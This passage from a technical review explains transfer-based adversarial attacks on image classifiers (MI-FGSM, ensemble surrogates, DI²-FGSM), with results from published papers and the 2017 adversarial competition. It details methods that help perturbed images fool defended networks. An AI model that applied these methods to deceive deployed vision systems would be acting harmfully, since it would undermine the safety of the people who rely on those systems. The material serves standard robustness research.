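| IncRes-v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| Res-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
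| Inc-v3ens3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

On the three normally trained targets, MI-FGSM more than doubled the success rate of I-FGSM, without a lower success rate on the surrogate. Across all 24 pairings of surrogate and target, its success rate was 1.8 to 3 times that of I-FGSM and always higher than that of FGSM. Its highest transfer success rate was 69.8%, from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3.

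Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in their 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a wider set of targets. These included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and differ a great deal from the Inception networks. MI-FGSM again did better than I-FGSM, scoring 28.1% against 15.7% on a transformer called Swin and 57.9% against 36.5% on VGG-16.

The gain over FGSM was about 3 to 9 points on the seven normally trained targets, much smaller than the gain of about 20 points in 2017, when the attack transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4. Both experiments used ε = 16, ten steps and a step size of 1.6, so the difference must come from the networks, the photographs (which Wang and colleagues shrank to 224 × 224 pixels) or how the results were counted.

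### The decay factor and the number of steps

Dong and colleagues chose μ by attacking Inception v3 with values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The success rate on each of the other three normally trained networks rose until about μ = 1 and then fell. On Inception v4, for example, the success rate was 22.8% at μ = 0, 48.8% at μ = 1, and 28.2% in the limit of very large μ, where the method becomes FGSM.

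Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, tested momentum decay factors on 10,000 images with VGG-16 as the surrogate and found that attacks transferred best at 1.0 or 1.2.

The number of steps matters more, although later evidence complicates the first results. Dong and colleagues varied it from 1 to 10. At one step both attacks are the same as FGSM, so both start with a 28.2% success rate on Inception v4. I-FGSM's rate then fell gradually to 22.8% at ten steps, while MI-FGSM's rose and stayed high. No step count they tested brought I-FGSM near MI-FGSM's 48.8%.

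With other surrogates, I-FGSM does quite well when run for only a few steps. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attacked Inception v3 from ResNet-50 and found that I-FGSM peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with twenty. MI-FGSM scored 36.3% on the same target with the usual ten steps. In Zhang and colleagues' averages over several targets, I-FGSM scored 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6% with ten steps. With the best settings for each attack, the scores were 51.6% and 56.7%, which narrowed the gap from nearly 20 points to 5. For a test on Google's image-labelling service, they tuned I-FGSM to two steps, and MI-FGSM to five steps with μ = 1.2.

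A good part of the doubling in transfer success that papers usually report for momentum comes from running I-FGSM for ten steps, which is a bad setting for it. Dong and colleagues used ten steps, and later work mostly copied the number. Momentum reliably removes the need to stop early. A one-step or two-step attack has to stop before it fully fools the surrogate, whereas MI-FGSM can run until it fools the surrogate nearly 100% of the time and still transfer.

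Dong and colleagues stopped at ten steps in that experiment. Tao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM also loses transfer after enough steps, though it is more stable than I-FGSM. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that classify events from video and sound together, where momentum reduces overfitting to the surrogate but enough steps bring it back.

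The step size matters too. With α = ε/T, a pixel value reaches the bound only if every step moves it in the same direction, so some later versions take larger steps and clip the result. Dong, Fu and colleagues set the step to 0.15ε (2.4 at ε = 16) in the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, so seven steps in one direction are enough to reach the bound. Zhang and colleagues tried steps from 0.8 to 1.2 times ε/T and found that larger ones improved several momentum attacks, although steps that are too large do harm.

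### The perturbation bound

Dong and colleagues also varied ε from 1 to 40, attacking Inception v3 and testing on Inception v3 itself and on ResNet-152. They fixed the step size at 1, so an attack at ε = 40 took 40 steps.

On Inception v3, both iterative attacks soon reached 100% success, while FGSM got worse at large ε, where the gradient at the original image is of little use. On ResNet-152, the success rates of all three attacks grew roughly in proportion to ε, and MI-FGSM's grew fastest. An attacker using MI-FGSM can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller, less visible change.

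Because ε and the number of steps rose together, this experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that MI-FGSM did not get visibly worse with more steps as long as ε also increased.

### Steadier updates

Dong and colleagues looked for the cause in the direction of the updates. For each of 1,000 photographs, they computed the cosine similarity between successive updates during an attack on Inception v3. Each update consists only of +α and −α, so the similarity is the share of pixel values that moved the same way twice in a row, minus the share that reversed. In the two-pixel example, successive updates have a similarity of 0 for I-FGSM and 1 for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM also had the higher similarity in the real attack.

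Successive updates are similar partly by construction. With μ = 1, the sum at the tenth step includes all nine gradients summed at the ninth, so the two sums will usually have similar signs whatever the network. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the path, but it can't show that this steadiness makes the examples transfer.

The paper suggests two reasons why momentum might help. One is that, although different networks have similar decision boundaries, each also has small regions near a photograph where only that network misclassifies the image. I-FGSM can get stuck in such a region, while momentum steadies the attack's path and makes it more likely to pass through.

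Momentum also makes the total change larger, because fewer reversals leave more pixel values near the bound, and larger changes transfer better. Size can't be the only reason, though, because FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full 16 units, a larger average change than MI-FGSM ever makes, and it transfers less well.

Tao and colleagues give a different explanation for why long attacks fail. Because the sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, I-FGSM is equivalent to gradient ascent in which each pixel value has its own step size, α/|gradient|. This step size grows as the gradient shrinks towards zero, which normally happens when the pixel value is near its best setting. In standard optimisation theory, step sizes should shrink over time. On this view, I-FGSM does badly because it overshoots and oscillates. Momentum reduces the problem, since a sum of past gradients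 fluctuates less than a single gradient, but MI-FGSM's step sizes don't shrink either.

Dong and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to fitting the surrogate too closely, while Tao and colleagues argue that it optimises badly even on the surrogate. Success rates on the surrogate can't show which explanation is right, because both attacks fool it almost every time, and an image can be misclassified long before its loss is as high as the bound allows.

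### Other bounds and targeted attacks

Any iterative attack can use momentum by replacing the current gradient with the running sum. When the attack bounds the L2 norm of the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), the step follows gₜ₊₁/‖gₜ₊₁‖₂ instead of the sign, so pixel values with larger accumulated gradients move further. Dong and colleagues set this bound to allow a root-mean-square change of at most 16.

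The momentum version, computed on Inception v3, fooled Inception v4 on 67.6% of photographs, compared with 39.9% for the plain iterative version and 41.0% for a single step. It also fooled the three defended networks on 44.4%, 45.5% and 33.9%, several times the figures in the table above. Most of that increase comes from the looser L2 bound, since a single L2 step already reached 34.6%, 34.9% and 26.2%. The L2 bound allows every change that the usual bound allows, and many others in which some pixel values move by far more than 16, further than any change used in training the defended networks.

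A targeted attack adds up gradients of the loss for the label the attacker wants, and each step subtracts the sign of the running sum instead of adding it. Momentum helps targeted attacks much less. Dong and colleagues thought it hopeless to transfer targeted examples from a single network, so they combined six networks and tripled the bound to ε = 48. Against a normally trained network outside the six, MI-FGSM then produced the chosen label on 11% to 18% of photographs, at least about twice as often as I-FGSM. Against a defended network, its success rate never exceeded 0.9%.

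Running a momentum attack for more steps doesn't make its targeted examples transfer. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports targeted success rates of only 0.1% or 0.2% for MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 at 10, 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes a similar test of the momentum attack that had won the 2017 contest. That attack took 20 steps because the contest limited computing time, but its targeted examples still didn't transfer with 1,000 steps.

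### Against the defended networks

Momentum raised success rates by about the same factor on the defended networks as on the others, but the rates on the defended networks started much lower. MI-FGSM succeeded more often with the other surrogates than with Inception v3. The table gives its success rates in percent, and the last row contains the 2026 measurements by Tao and colleagues on other photographs.

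| Surrogate | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 7.8 |
| Inc-v4 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 9.6 |
| IncRes-v2 | 26.1 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| Res-152 | 22.1 | 21.7 | 12.9 |
| ResNet-50 (Tao and colleagues) | 22.0 | 22.5 | 14.9 |

The highest figure in each column is nearly double the success rate of the strongest of Tramèr and colleagues' 20 transferred attacks, so a single surrogate with momentum was enough to show that their suite had understated the risk. The 2026 figures for ResNet-50 are close to those for the larger ResNet-152, which suggests that the results don't depend much on which photographs are used.

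The choice of surrogate makes a large difference. Inception v3 is the weakest of the four surrogates against each of the three targets, all of which had trained against it. Inception-ResNet v2 supplied training examples for Inc-v3ens4 but not for Inc-v3ens3, and attacks from it fooled Inc-v3ens4 on 20.9% of photographs and Inc-v3ens3 on 26.1%. Attacks from Inception v3 and ResNet-152 fooled the two almost equally often. This fits the idea that ensemble adversarial training protects best against the networks that supplied its examples. However, this is only one pairing, and attacks from Inception v4, which neither network had trained against, also fooled Inc-v3ens3 slightly more often.

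Even the best of these attacks left IncRes-v2ens correct on more than 84% of the photographs, and Dong and colleagues called the single-surrogate attack ineffective against the adversarially trained networks. Their winning entries in the 2017 contest, described in Kurakin and colleagues' report, used momentum to attack several networks at once.

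## What does attacking several networks at once add?

To fool the defended networks more often, attackers attacked several surrogates at once, using the same steps. Liu and colleagues had proposed this in 2016, hypothesizing that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. Dong and colleagues extend their comparison between crafting an adversarial example and training a network to include this method. The adversarial example corresponds to the network, the surrogates to its training data, and the target to the test data. By this analogy, more surrogates help for the same reason that more training data does.

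Liu and colleagues tested attacks on several networks at once, using five normally trained networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They held out each network in turn and computed untargeted examples on the other four. The held-out network classified at most 6% of these examples correctly. With examples computed on a single network, this figure ranged from 5% to 39%, even though those examples changed the photographs more (a root mean square change of about 23 units per pixel value, compared with 17). Accuracy was lowest for the held-out ResNets, at 0% to 2%, perhaps because the attacked networks included the other two ResNets.

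Targeted attacks gained more from the extra surrogates. With one surrogate, another network returned the label the attacker wanted on at most 4% of photographs. With four, the rate was between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50). The changes were larger here, at about 30 units, but Liu and colleagues had found that larger changes alone didn't make target labels transfer from a single surrogate. On Clarifai.com, 18% of the targeted examples from four surrogates received a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those from VGG-16 alone.

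These gains required many steps. With a single gradient step, targeted examples made with four surrogates transferred no better than those made with one. Part of the reason may be that different networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular. If four perpendicular gradients have the same length, their average has a cosine of 1/√4 = 0.5 with each of them, so a small step along the average raises each network's loss only half as much as an equal step along that network's own gradient.

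### Averaging logits, probabilities or losses

To attack K networks together, the attacker has to turn their outputs into one loss. Each network k gets a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1. Liu and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities. Dong and colleagues proposed averaging the logits instead, and also tested averaging the losses:

Logits: J = −ln softmax(Σₖ wₖ·lₖ(x))_y

Probabilities: J = −ln(Σₖ wₖ·pₖ(x)_y)

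Losses: J = Σₖ wₖ·Jₖ(x, y) = −Σₖ wₖ·ln pₖ(x)_y

Here lₖ(x) is the list of logits from network k, pₖ(x) is its list of probabilities, and the subscript y selects the entry for the correct label. The rest of MI-FGSM stays the same, but each step needs a backward pass through every surrogate.

An invented example with two labels and two equally weighted networks shows how averaging logits, probabilities and losses differ. A network's lead is the correct label's logit minus the other label's logit. Partway through an untargeted attack, network A still has a lead of 6, so its probability for the correct label is 0.998. The attack has already fooled network B, whose lead is −2 and whose probability for the correct label is 0.119. Averaging the logits gives a lead of 2 and a loss of 0.13. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.558 and a loss of 0.58. Averaging the two networks' losses, 0.002 and 2.127,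 gives 1.06.

The attacker follows the gradient, so the size of the loss matters less than how fast it rises as each network's lead falls:

| What the attacker averages | Combined loss | Rise per unit fall in A's lead | Rise per unit fall in B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.13 | 0.0596 | 0.0596 |
| Probabilities | 0.58 | 0.0022 | 0.0940 |
| Losses | 1.06 | 0.0012 | 0.4404 |

With averaged logits, lowering either lead is equally worthwhile. With averaged probabilities, B counts 43 times as much as A, and with averaged losses 356 times as much, so the attack spends nearly all its effort on the network it has already fooled. (In a real attack, each network's influence also depends on how steeply its lead changes with the pixel values.)

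Dong and colleagues prefer logits for a different reason, arguing that logits carry finer detail about each network's output. They compared the three methods on the four normally trained networks, holding out one and attacking the other three with ε = 16 and ten steps. The table shows MI-FGSM's success rates on the held-out network, in percent, next to the best rate it reached using only one of the three surrogates.

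| Hold-out network | Logits | Probabilities | Losses | Best single surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 69.8 |
| Inc-v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| IncRes-v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| Res-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 | 50.6 |

Attacking three surrogates with averaged logits added 18 to 22 points over the best single surrogate. The choice of what to average mattered less. Averaging logits beat averaging probabilities by 3 to 5 points and averaging losses by 4 to 9, and it also did best on every hold-out network for FGSM and I-FGSM. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the comparison with four other surrogates and four other normally trained targets. Averaging logits again did best of the three, with 82.3% against 72.4% and 73.5% for the other two, but attacking the surrogates one after another, without averaging, reached 85.2%.

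The order can change for targeted attacks, which lower the loss for the wanted label. Suppose the attacker in the example wants the second label, to which A gives a probability of 0.002 and B 0.881. Averaging losses now gives A, the network the attacker has yet to fool, about eight times as much influence as B, while averaging probabilities still gives B 43 times as much as A. FatFingers, a team in the 2017 competition, found that averaging losses beat averaging probabilities for targeted attacks. The team argued that the averaged loss is never smaller than the loss of the averaged probabilities, so lowering the first also limits the second. The inequality gives no such guarantee for untargeted attacks, which raise the loss.

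### Which surrogates the attacker has

An attack's success rate on a defended network depends heavily on the surrogates used, and papers don't always distinguish three settings. In the first, the attacker has one normally trained surrogate, as in most of the single-surrogate results so far. In the second, the surrogates include networks defended in the same way as the target, but not the target itself. In the third, the attacker has several surrogates, all normally trained, and needs no knowledge of the defence.

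The result that first showed the three defended networks to be vulnerable used defended surrogates. Dong and colleagues held out one defended network and averaged the logits of the other six networks in their set: the four normally trained ones and the other two defended ones. The attacks took 20 steps at ε = 16. These are the success rates on the hold-out network, in percent:

| Hold-out network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
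|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 37.6 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 15.0 | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 |

Attacking several networks at once raised MI-FGSM's success rates 8 to 19 points above the best it achieved with one normally trained surrogate. FGSM gained almost nothing from the extra surrogates, which fits what Tramèr and colleagues found when they combined their hold-out networks.

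The attacker here had a large advantage, because Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 are so similar in design and training that having one is close to having the other. However, later evidence suggests that the defended surrogates were not the reason the attack worked.

Dong and colleagues (2019) attacked the same three targets using only the four normally trained networks, running ten steps of MI-FGSM on the networks' averaged logits. These results are in the table beside the earlier ones.

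| Surrogates for MI-FGSM | Paper | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single normally trained network | 2017 | 26.1 | 21.7 | 15.7 |
| Six networks, two of them defended | 2017 | 37.6 | 40.3 | 23.3 |
| Best single normally trained network | 2019 | 31.3 | 27.2 | 19.7 |
| Four normally trained networks | 2019 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 32.8 |

Attacking the four normally trained networks together worked better than attacking the six, by 8 to 13 points. The 2019 photographs explain some of this gap, since single-surrogate rates were also higher on them, by up to 6 points. The different number of steps can't fully explain the rest, because FGSM always takes one step and shows a similar gap. The most likely remaining cause is that the defended surrogates weakened the attack. Tramèr and colleagues had found that examples computed on adversarially trained networks transfer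 poorly, and including such networks in the average may dilute the useful gradients.

The competition report by Kurakin and colleagues includes a more direct test. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose defence came fourth, computed examples at ε = 16 on three sets of networks and tested them on Inception v4, which was in none of the sets. Examples from seven normally trained networks fooled it on 80.6% of images. The rate fell to 62.5% when four adversarially trained networks replaced two of the seven, and to 21.9% with the four adversarially trained networks alone. Examples from the seven normally trained networks also fooled Inc-v3ens3 on 38.1% of images and IncRes-v2ens on 23.8%, almost exactly the rates that Dong and colleagues reached with defended surrogates. Berdibekov's attack was different from theirs, and the percentages are all multiples of 1/160, which suggests a sample of only 160 images.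 Still, an attacker doesn't seem to have needed any defended networks to reach these rates. The 2019 paper's four surrogates averaged 82% over eight defences once the attack also smoothed its gradients and randomly resized its inputs.

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues (not the 2016 team) used up to 64 normally trained surrogates for targeted attacks at ε = 8. The success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. This also held for a target trained with ensemble adversarial training. With plain averaging, the gradients increasingly cancelled out as the number of surrogates grew to 30, and MI-FGSM stalled, so the team used a method that favours directions on which the surrogates' gradients agree.

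### The 2017 competition

In the competition, every attack faced every defence, with ε between 4 and 16. The final round used 5,000 secret images, and attacks had 500 seconds for each batch of 100. Attackers could not query the defences, although three development rounds let teams see how their entries scored. Untargeted attacks didn't receive the correct labels either, so they had to get them from their own classifier.

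An untargeted attack earned a point whenever a defence mislabelled one of its images, and a targeted attack only when the defence returned the chosen label. The organisers scaled the totals so that 100% meant success on every image against every defence. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks under the team name TsAIL. Their untargeted entry was MI-FGSM with ten steps, μ = 1 and averaged logits from eight networks. Seven of these were the networks in their paper, with a weight of 1/7.25 each. The eighth was the Inception v3 that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had made by single-step adversarial training, with a weight of 0.25/7.25. (The organisers' report lists a ResNet with 101 layers where the paper has Res-152.)

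All three public defended networks were therefore among the surrogates. Against the organisers' baseline defence, IncRes-v2ens, which had led the first development round, the winning attack was a white-box attack. It also came close to one against some of the competitors' defences. The runner-up among the defences put random resizing and padding in front of IncRes-v2ens, and Berdibekov's blurred the image slightly before passing it to a group of public adversarially trained networks. In both cases the attacker had the classifier's weights and lacked only the preprocessing. The final scores thus mix white-box success with transfer:

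| Untargeted attack | Final score | Lowest success rate on any one defence |
|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |
| FGSM (organisers' baseline) | 34.6% | 1.7% |

The winner beat the second entry by half a point, but its lowest success rate against any single defence was much lower than the second entry's. In a later test against the top three defences and three baselines, adding random resizing to the winning attack raised its average success rate.

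The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, averaged the losses of seven networks over small random distortions of the image. Two of the seven were adversarially trained, including IncRes-v2ens. In hold-out tests at ε = 16, the attack fooled Inception v4 on 91.7% of images, Inc-v3ens3 on 62.8% and Inc-v3ens4 on 58.1%. The last two rates are well above the 37.6% and 40.3% of Dong and colleagues, but Huang had only checked that Inception v3 labelled the photographs correctly, so the other networks may have mislabelled some of them even before the attack.

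Huang also noticed that undefended networks were usually fooled within three or four steps, while adversarially trained ones took longer, and that there was little point in keeping the fooled networks in the average. The final program therefore used different sets of surrogates at different steps. In the targeted track, FatFingers similarly dropped a network from a step when its loss was already small enough. Both methods focus the attack on the networks it has not yet fooled.

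The iwiwi team instead trained a network to turn a clean photograph into an adversarial one in a single pass, using eight public classifiers as surrogates, including all three defended ones. The network removed fine texture and added jigsaw-like patterns, and classifiers often labelled the resulting images "jigsaw puzzle".

Scores in the targeted track were much lower: 40.2% for TsAIL, 36.9% for Sangxia and 20.0% for the best baseline. TsAIL had seen no transfer of targeted examples in its own tests, so it attacked networks that it expected defenders to use. When ε was below 8, it ran 40 steps on Inception v3 and IncRes-v2ens, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. For larger bounds, it ran 20 steps on five networks, with weights of 4/11 each for Inception v3 and IncRes-v2ens and 1/11 each for Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and the single-step Inception v3. Four of the five were adversarially trained. The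 entry succeeded largely because TsAIL guessed which public networks the defenders would build on.

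## How does randomly resizing and padding the image help?

Momentum changes how an attacker combines gradients, but every gradient still comes from the same network, with the image at the same size and position. Xie and colleagues (2018) proposed randomly changing the image's size and position before computing each gradient.

Like Dong and colleagues, they blamed the poor transfer of I-FGSM on overfitting to the surrogate. People who train image classifiers reduce overfitting with data augmentation, which means randomly resizing, cropping or rotating the training photographs while keeping the labels, so that the network can't rely on a pixel being in an exact place. In an attack, the surrogate corresponds to the training data. A random resizing followed by the surrogate is a slightly different function of the original pixels than the surrogate alone, so each new resizing gives the attacker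 something like an extra surrogate without another set of weights.

### The defence behind the attack

The same group had first used random resizing to protect a classifier. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) randomly resized and padded images before passing them to an existing network. Their defence, usually called R&P, enlarges the 299 × 299 image to a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The network needs no retraining and loses little accuracy on clean photographs. With R&P, Inception v3 still correctly labelled 97.3% of the clean photographs it had labelled correctly without the defence, and IncRes-v2ens 99.2%.

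They tested the defence with FGSM and with two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (C&W), which look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Both iterative attacks reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 0%. When the images were randomly resized and padded first, the network correctly classified 98.3% of the DeepFool examples and 96.9% of the C&W examples. The defence helped much less against FGSM at ε = 10, raising accuracy from 33.0% to 52.4%.

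Another test used 500 images that filled all but one row and one column of the frame, which left four possible positions. The attacker computed examples that fooled Inception v3 in three positions, and the defence used the fourth. Accuracy rose from 0.9% to 97.2% for DeepFool and from 0.8% to 70.2% for C&W, but only from 34.5% to 38.8% for FGSM at ε = 10. A shift of one pixel was enough to defeat most of the DeepFool and C&W examples. The test probably exaggerates how weak iterative attacks are in general, because DeepFool and C&W aim to land just past the decision boundary, whereas I-FGSM keeps increasing the loss after the network misclassifies the image.

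R&P failed against an attacker who had the weights and knew about the randomization. Xie and colleagues (2017) had considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible. Their strongest test, an attack on 21 fixed patterns together, left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues (2018) found that this attack overfitted to the fixed patterns. When they drew new random patterns at every step, accuracy fell to 0% at an ε of about 8. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the image in all ten random draws.

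### The algorithm

The diverse inputs iterative fast gradient sign method, DI²-FGSM, applies almost the same transformation during the attack. At each step, the attacker resizes and pads the current image with probability p, and otherwise uses it unchanged. If T(x; p) stands for the result, the running sum of MI-FGSM becomes

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓJ(T(x*ₙ; p), y) / ‖∇ₓJ(T(x*ₙ; p), y)‖₁

The attacker then steps by α in the direction of the accumulated gradient's sign and clips any change larger than ε. This method is called DI²-FGSM when μ = 0 and M-DI²-FGSM when μ = 1, though later papers usually call the second version DIM. DIM differs from MI-FGSM only in using the transformation T.

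In the group's published program, *attack.py*, T picks a whole number from 299 to 329 as the new side length, enlarges the image by repeating some rows and columns, and places it at a random position in a 330 × 330 frame.

Suppose the program picks a side length of 315. It enlarges the 299-pixel image by repeating 16 rows and 16 columns, which leaves 15 rows and 15 columns of the frame to fill. It might put 4 of those rows above the image and 11 below, and 9 of the columns to the left and 6 to the right. It fills them with zeros, which are mid-grey rather than black because the program rescales pixel values to run from −1 to 1.

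The network computes the loss on the enlarged image, and the backward pass continues through the padding and resizing to the original image's 268,203 values. The border adds nothing to the gradient. A pixel value that appears twice in the enlarged image gets the sum of the gradients at its two copies. The attacker then updates the 299 × 299 image, discards the enlarged one, and chooses a new random size and padding for the next step.

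This version of T can produce 10,416 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues (2018) set p = 0.5, α = 1 and ε = 15. With these settings the program takes 18 steps, so a typical attack uses about nine of the combinations. Each step still needs only one backward pass.

Particular values of p, μ and the number of steps give the older attacks:

| Attack | p | μ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
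| FGSM | 0 | any | one, of size ε |
| I-FGSM | 0 | 0 | several |
| MI-FGSM | 0 | above 0, usually 1 | several |
| DI²-FGSM | above 0 | 0 | several |
| M-DI²-FGSM | above 0 | above 0, usually 1 | several |

### One random copy or an average of many

Random transformations were not new to attacks. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and Inception v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises the average result over a whole distribution of transformations, such as rotations, changes of lighting and camera noise. Athalye and colleagues (2018) used the same method to break R&P. For an untargeted attack, and without the penalty that the turtle's makers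 put on visible changes, the gradient at each step is

(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓJ(Tₖ(x*), y)

where T₁ to T_K are K random transformations. The researchers used K = 40 for their 3D objects, which means 40 transformed copies at every step.

Xie and colleagues (2018) list three differences between EOT and their own method, DI²-FGSM. EOT assumes access to the target's weights, is designed for robustness to the transformations rather than transfer to other networks, and averages over many transformed copies of the image at each step, whereas DI²-FGSM uses one.

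In practice the two calculations are close, and EOT with K = 1 is nearly the same as DI²-FGSM with p = 1. Momentum also averages somewhat, since at μ = 1 the running sum gives equal weight to the gradients from all the random copies so far, although the image changes slightly between steps. The more important difference is that Xie and colleagues tested the method on networks the attacker couldn't inspect.

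Sangxia Huang's entry in the 2017 competition had already used random distortions to improve transfer. According to the report by Kurakin and colleagues, these were small projective transformations, which can shift, scale, rotate and tilt the image. Huang dropped the distortions for targeted attacks because they severely reduced success even on the surrogates. The distorted attacks usually produced a wrong label, but not the intended one.

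### Results with one surrogate

Of the four surrogates that Xie and colleagues (2018) tested, ResNet-152 was the strongest. These are the success rates of its examples, in percent:

| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | DI²-FGSM | MI-FGSM | M-DI²-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-152 (the surrogate itself) | 75.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Inc-v3 | 34.4 | 20.8 | 53.8 | 50.1 | 78.9 |
| Inc-v4 | 28.5 | 17.2 | 49.0 | 44.1 | 76.5 |
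| IncRes-v2 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 44.8 | 42.2 | 74.8 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 18.2 | 35.2 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 11.1 | 15.2 | 29.4 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 6.0 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 19.0 |

Against Inc-v3ens3, adding only momentum to I-FGSM multiplied its success rate by 3.4, and adding only random resizing multiplied it by 2.4. Adding both multiplied it by 6.5, not far below the product of the two factors. This suggests that the two changes mostly fix different faults, as Xie and colleagues had expected.

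The factors look large partly because I-FGSM is a weak baseline after 18 steps. FGSM did better than I-FGSM on every target other than the surrogate, and DI²-FGSM barely beat FGSM on the defended networks. With the three other surrogates, DI²-FGSM did no better than FGSM on any defended network. Random resizing did not help much on these networks without momentum.

The gain over MI-FGSM is a fairer measure. Across the four surrogates and three defended targets, adding random resizing and padding multiplied MI-FGSM's success rate by 1.5 to 2.1. The gain ranged from 2.3 percentage points (Inception v3 against IncRes-v2ens) to 17 (ResNet-152 against Inc-v3ens3).

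Resizing and padding also helps an attack that doesn't use the sign step. Xie and colleagues added it to the C&W attack, which uses a different optimiser, and tested it on 1,000 photographs. Examples from ResNet-152 then fooled Inception v3 on 33.0% of photographs instead of 11.4%, and Inc-v3ens3 on 13.1% instead of 4.4%. They also tried rotating and flipping the image instead, but the resulting examples transferred less well. Later attacks use many other transformations.

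### Results with six surrogates

Even the best single surrogate left IncRes-v2ens correct on 81% of photographs, so Xie and colleagues held out each of the seven networks in turn and attacked the other six, averaging their logits. When the target was a defended network, the six surrogates included the other two defended ones. The table gives the success rates on the hold-out network, in percent:

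| Hold-out network | I-FGSM | DI²-FGSM | MI-FGSM | M-DI²-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 12.9 | 36.3 | 22.8 | 44.6 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 15.1 | 35.0 | 26.1 | 44.5 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 8.8 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 39.4 |

With six surrogates, random resizing alone did better than momentum alone on all three defended networks, whereas momentum did better with one surrogate. Adding momentum to resizing raised the success rate by 8 to 10 points. The combined attack, M-DI²-FGSM, had success rates of 71% to 81% on the four normally trained hold-out networks.

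How much resizing adds depends on the baseline. In this table, M-DI²-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by 18 to 24 points. But Dong and colleagues had already reached higher rates using MI-FGSM with the same six surrogates, and M-DI²-FGSM beats their rates by only 7, 4 and 16 points. They used different photographs, an ε one unit larger, and 20 steps of 0.8 where Xie and colleagues used 18 steps of 1. These differences don't obviously explain a gap of up to 15 points between two runs of the same attack.

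### Probability, steps and step size

Xie and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, always attacking six surrogates at ε = 15. They first raised p from 0 to 1, which increased the success rate on hold-out networks and lowered it on the surrogates. At small p, transforming only a few of the inputs raised transfer a lot and reduced success on the surrogates only a little. They recommend p = 1 if the target is unlike any existing network, and a moderate value if it may contain networks that the attacker has.

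Next they raised the number of steps from 15 to 31. The success rate of DI²-FGSM on the hold-out networks kept rising, whereas I-FGSM, which lacks the random resizing, usually transfers worse the longer it runs. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the overfitting argument, because at a step size of 1 a pixel value needs at least 15 steps to reach the bound, so extra steps also make the total change larger. M-DI²-FGSM also improved with more steps, except on the defended networks, where steps beyond the usual number didn't help. The gap between the two attacks narrowed as the number of steps grew.

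Xie et al. also tried smaller steps, taking proportionally more of them so that the total distance stayed at ε. Both attacks then fooled the surrogates more often. On hold-out networks, DI²-FGSM hardly changed, while M-DI²-FGSM improved. An attacker using M-DI²-FGSM can therefore improve transfer somewhat by running more backward passes.

### The three best competition defences

The best-known result for M-DI²-FGSM comes from a rerun of part of the 2017 competition. Xie and colleagues attacked 5,000 images using the winning team's eight surrogate models and settings. They drew ε the same way the organisers had and applied random resizing with probability p = 0.4. They tested the attack on their own rebuilt versions of the top three defences and on three of the organisers' baselines.

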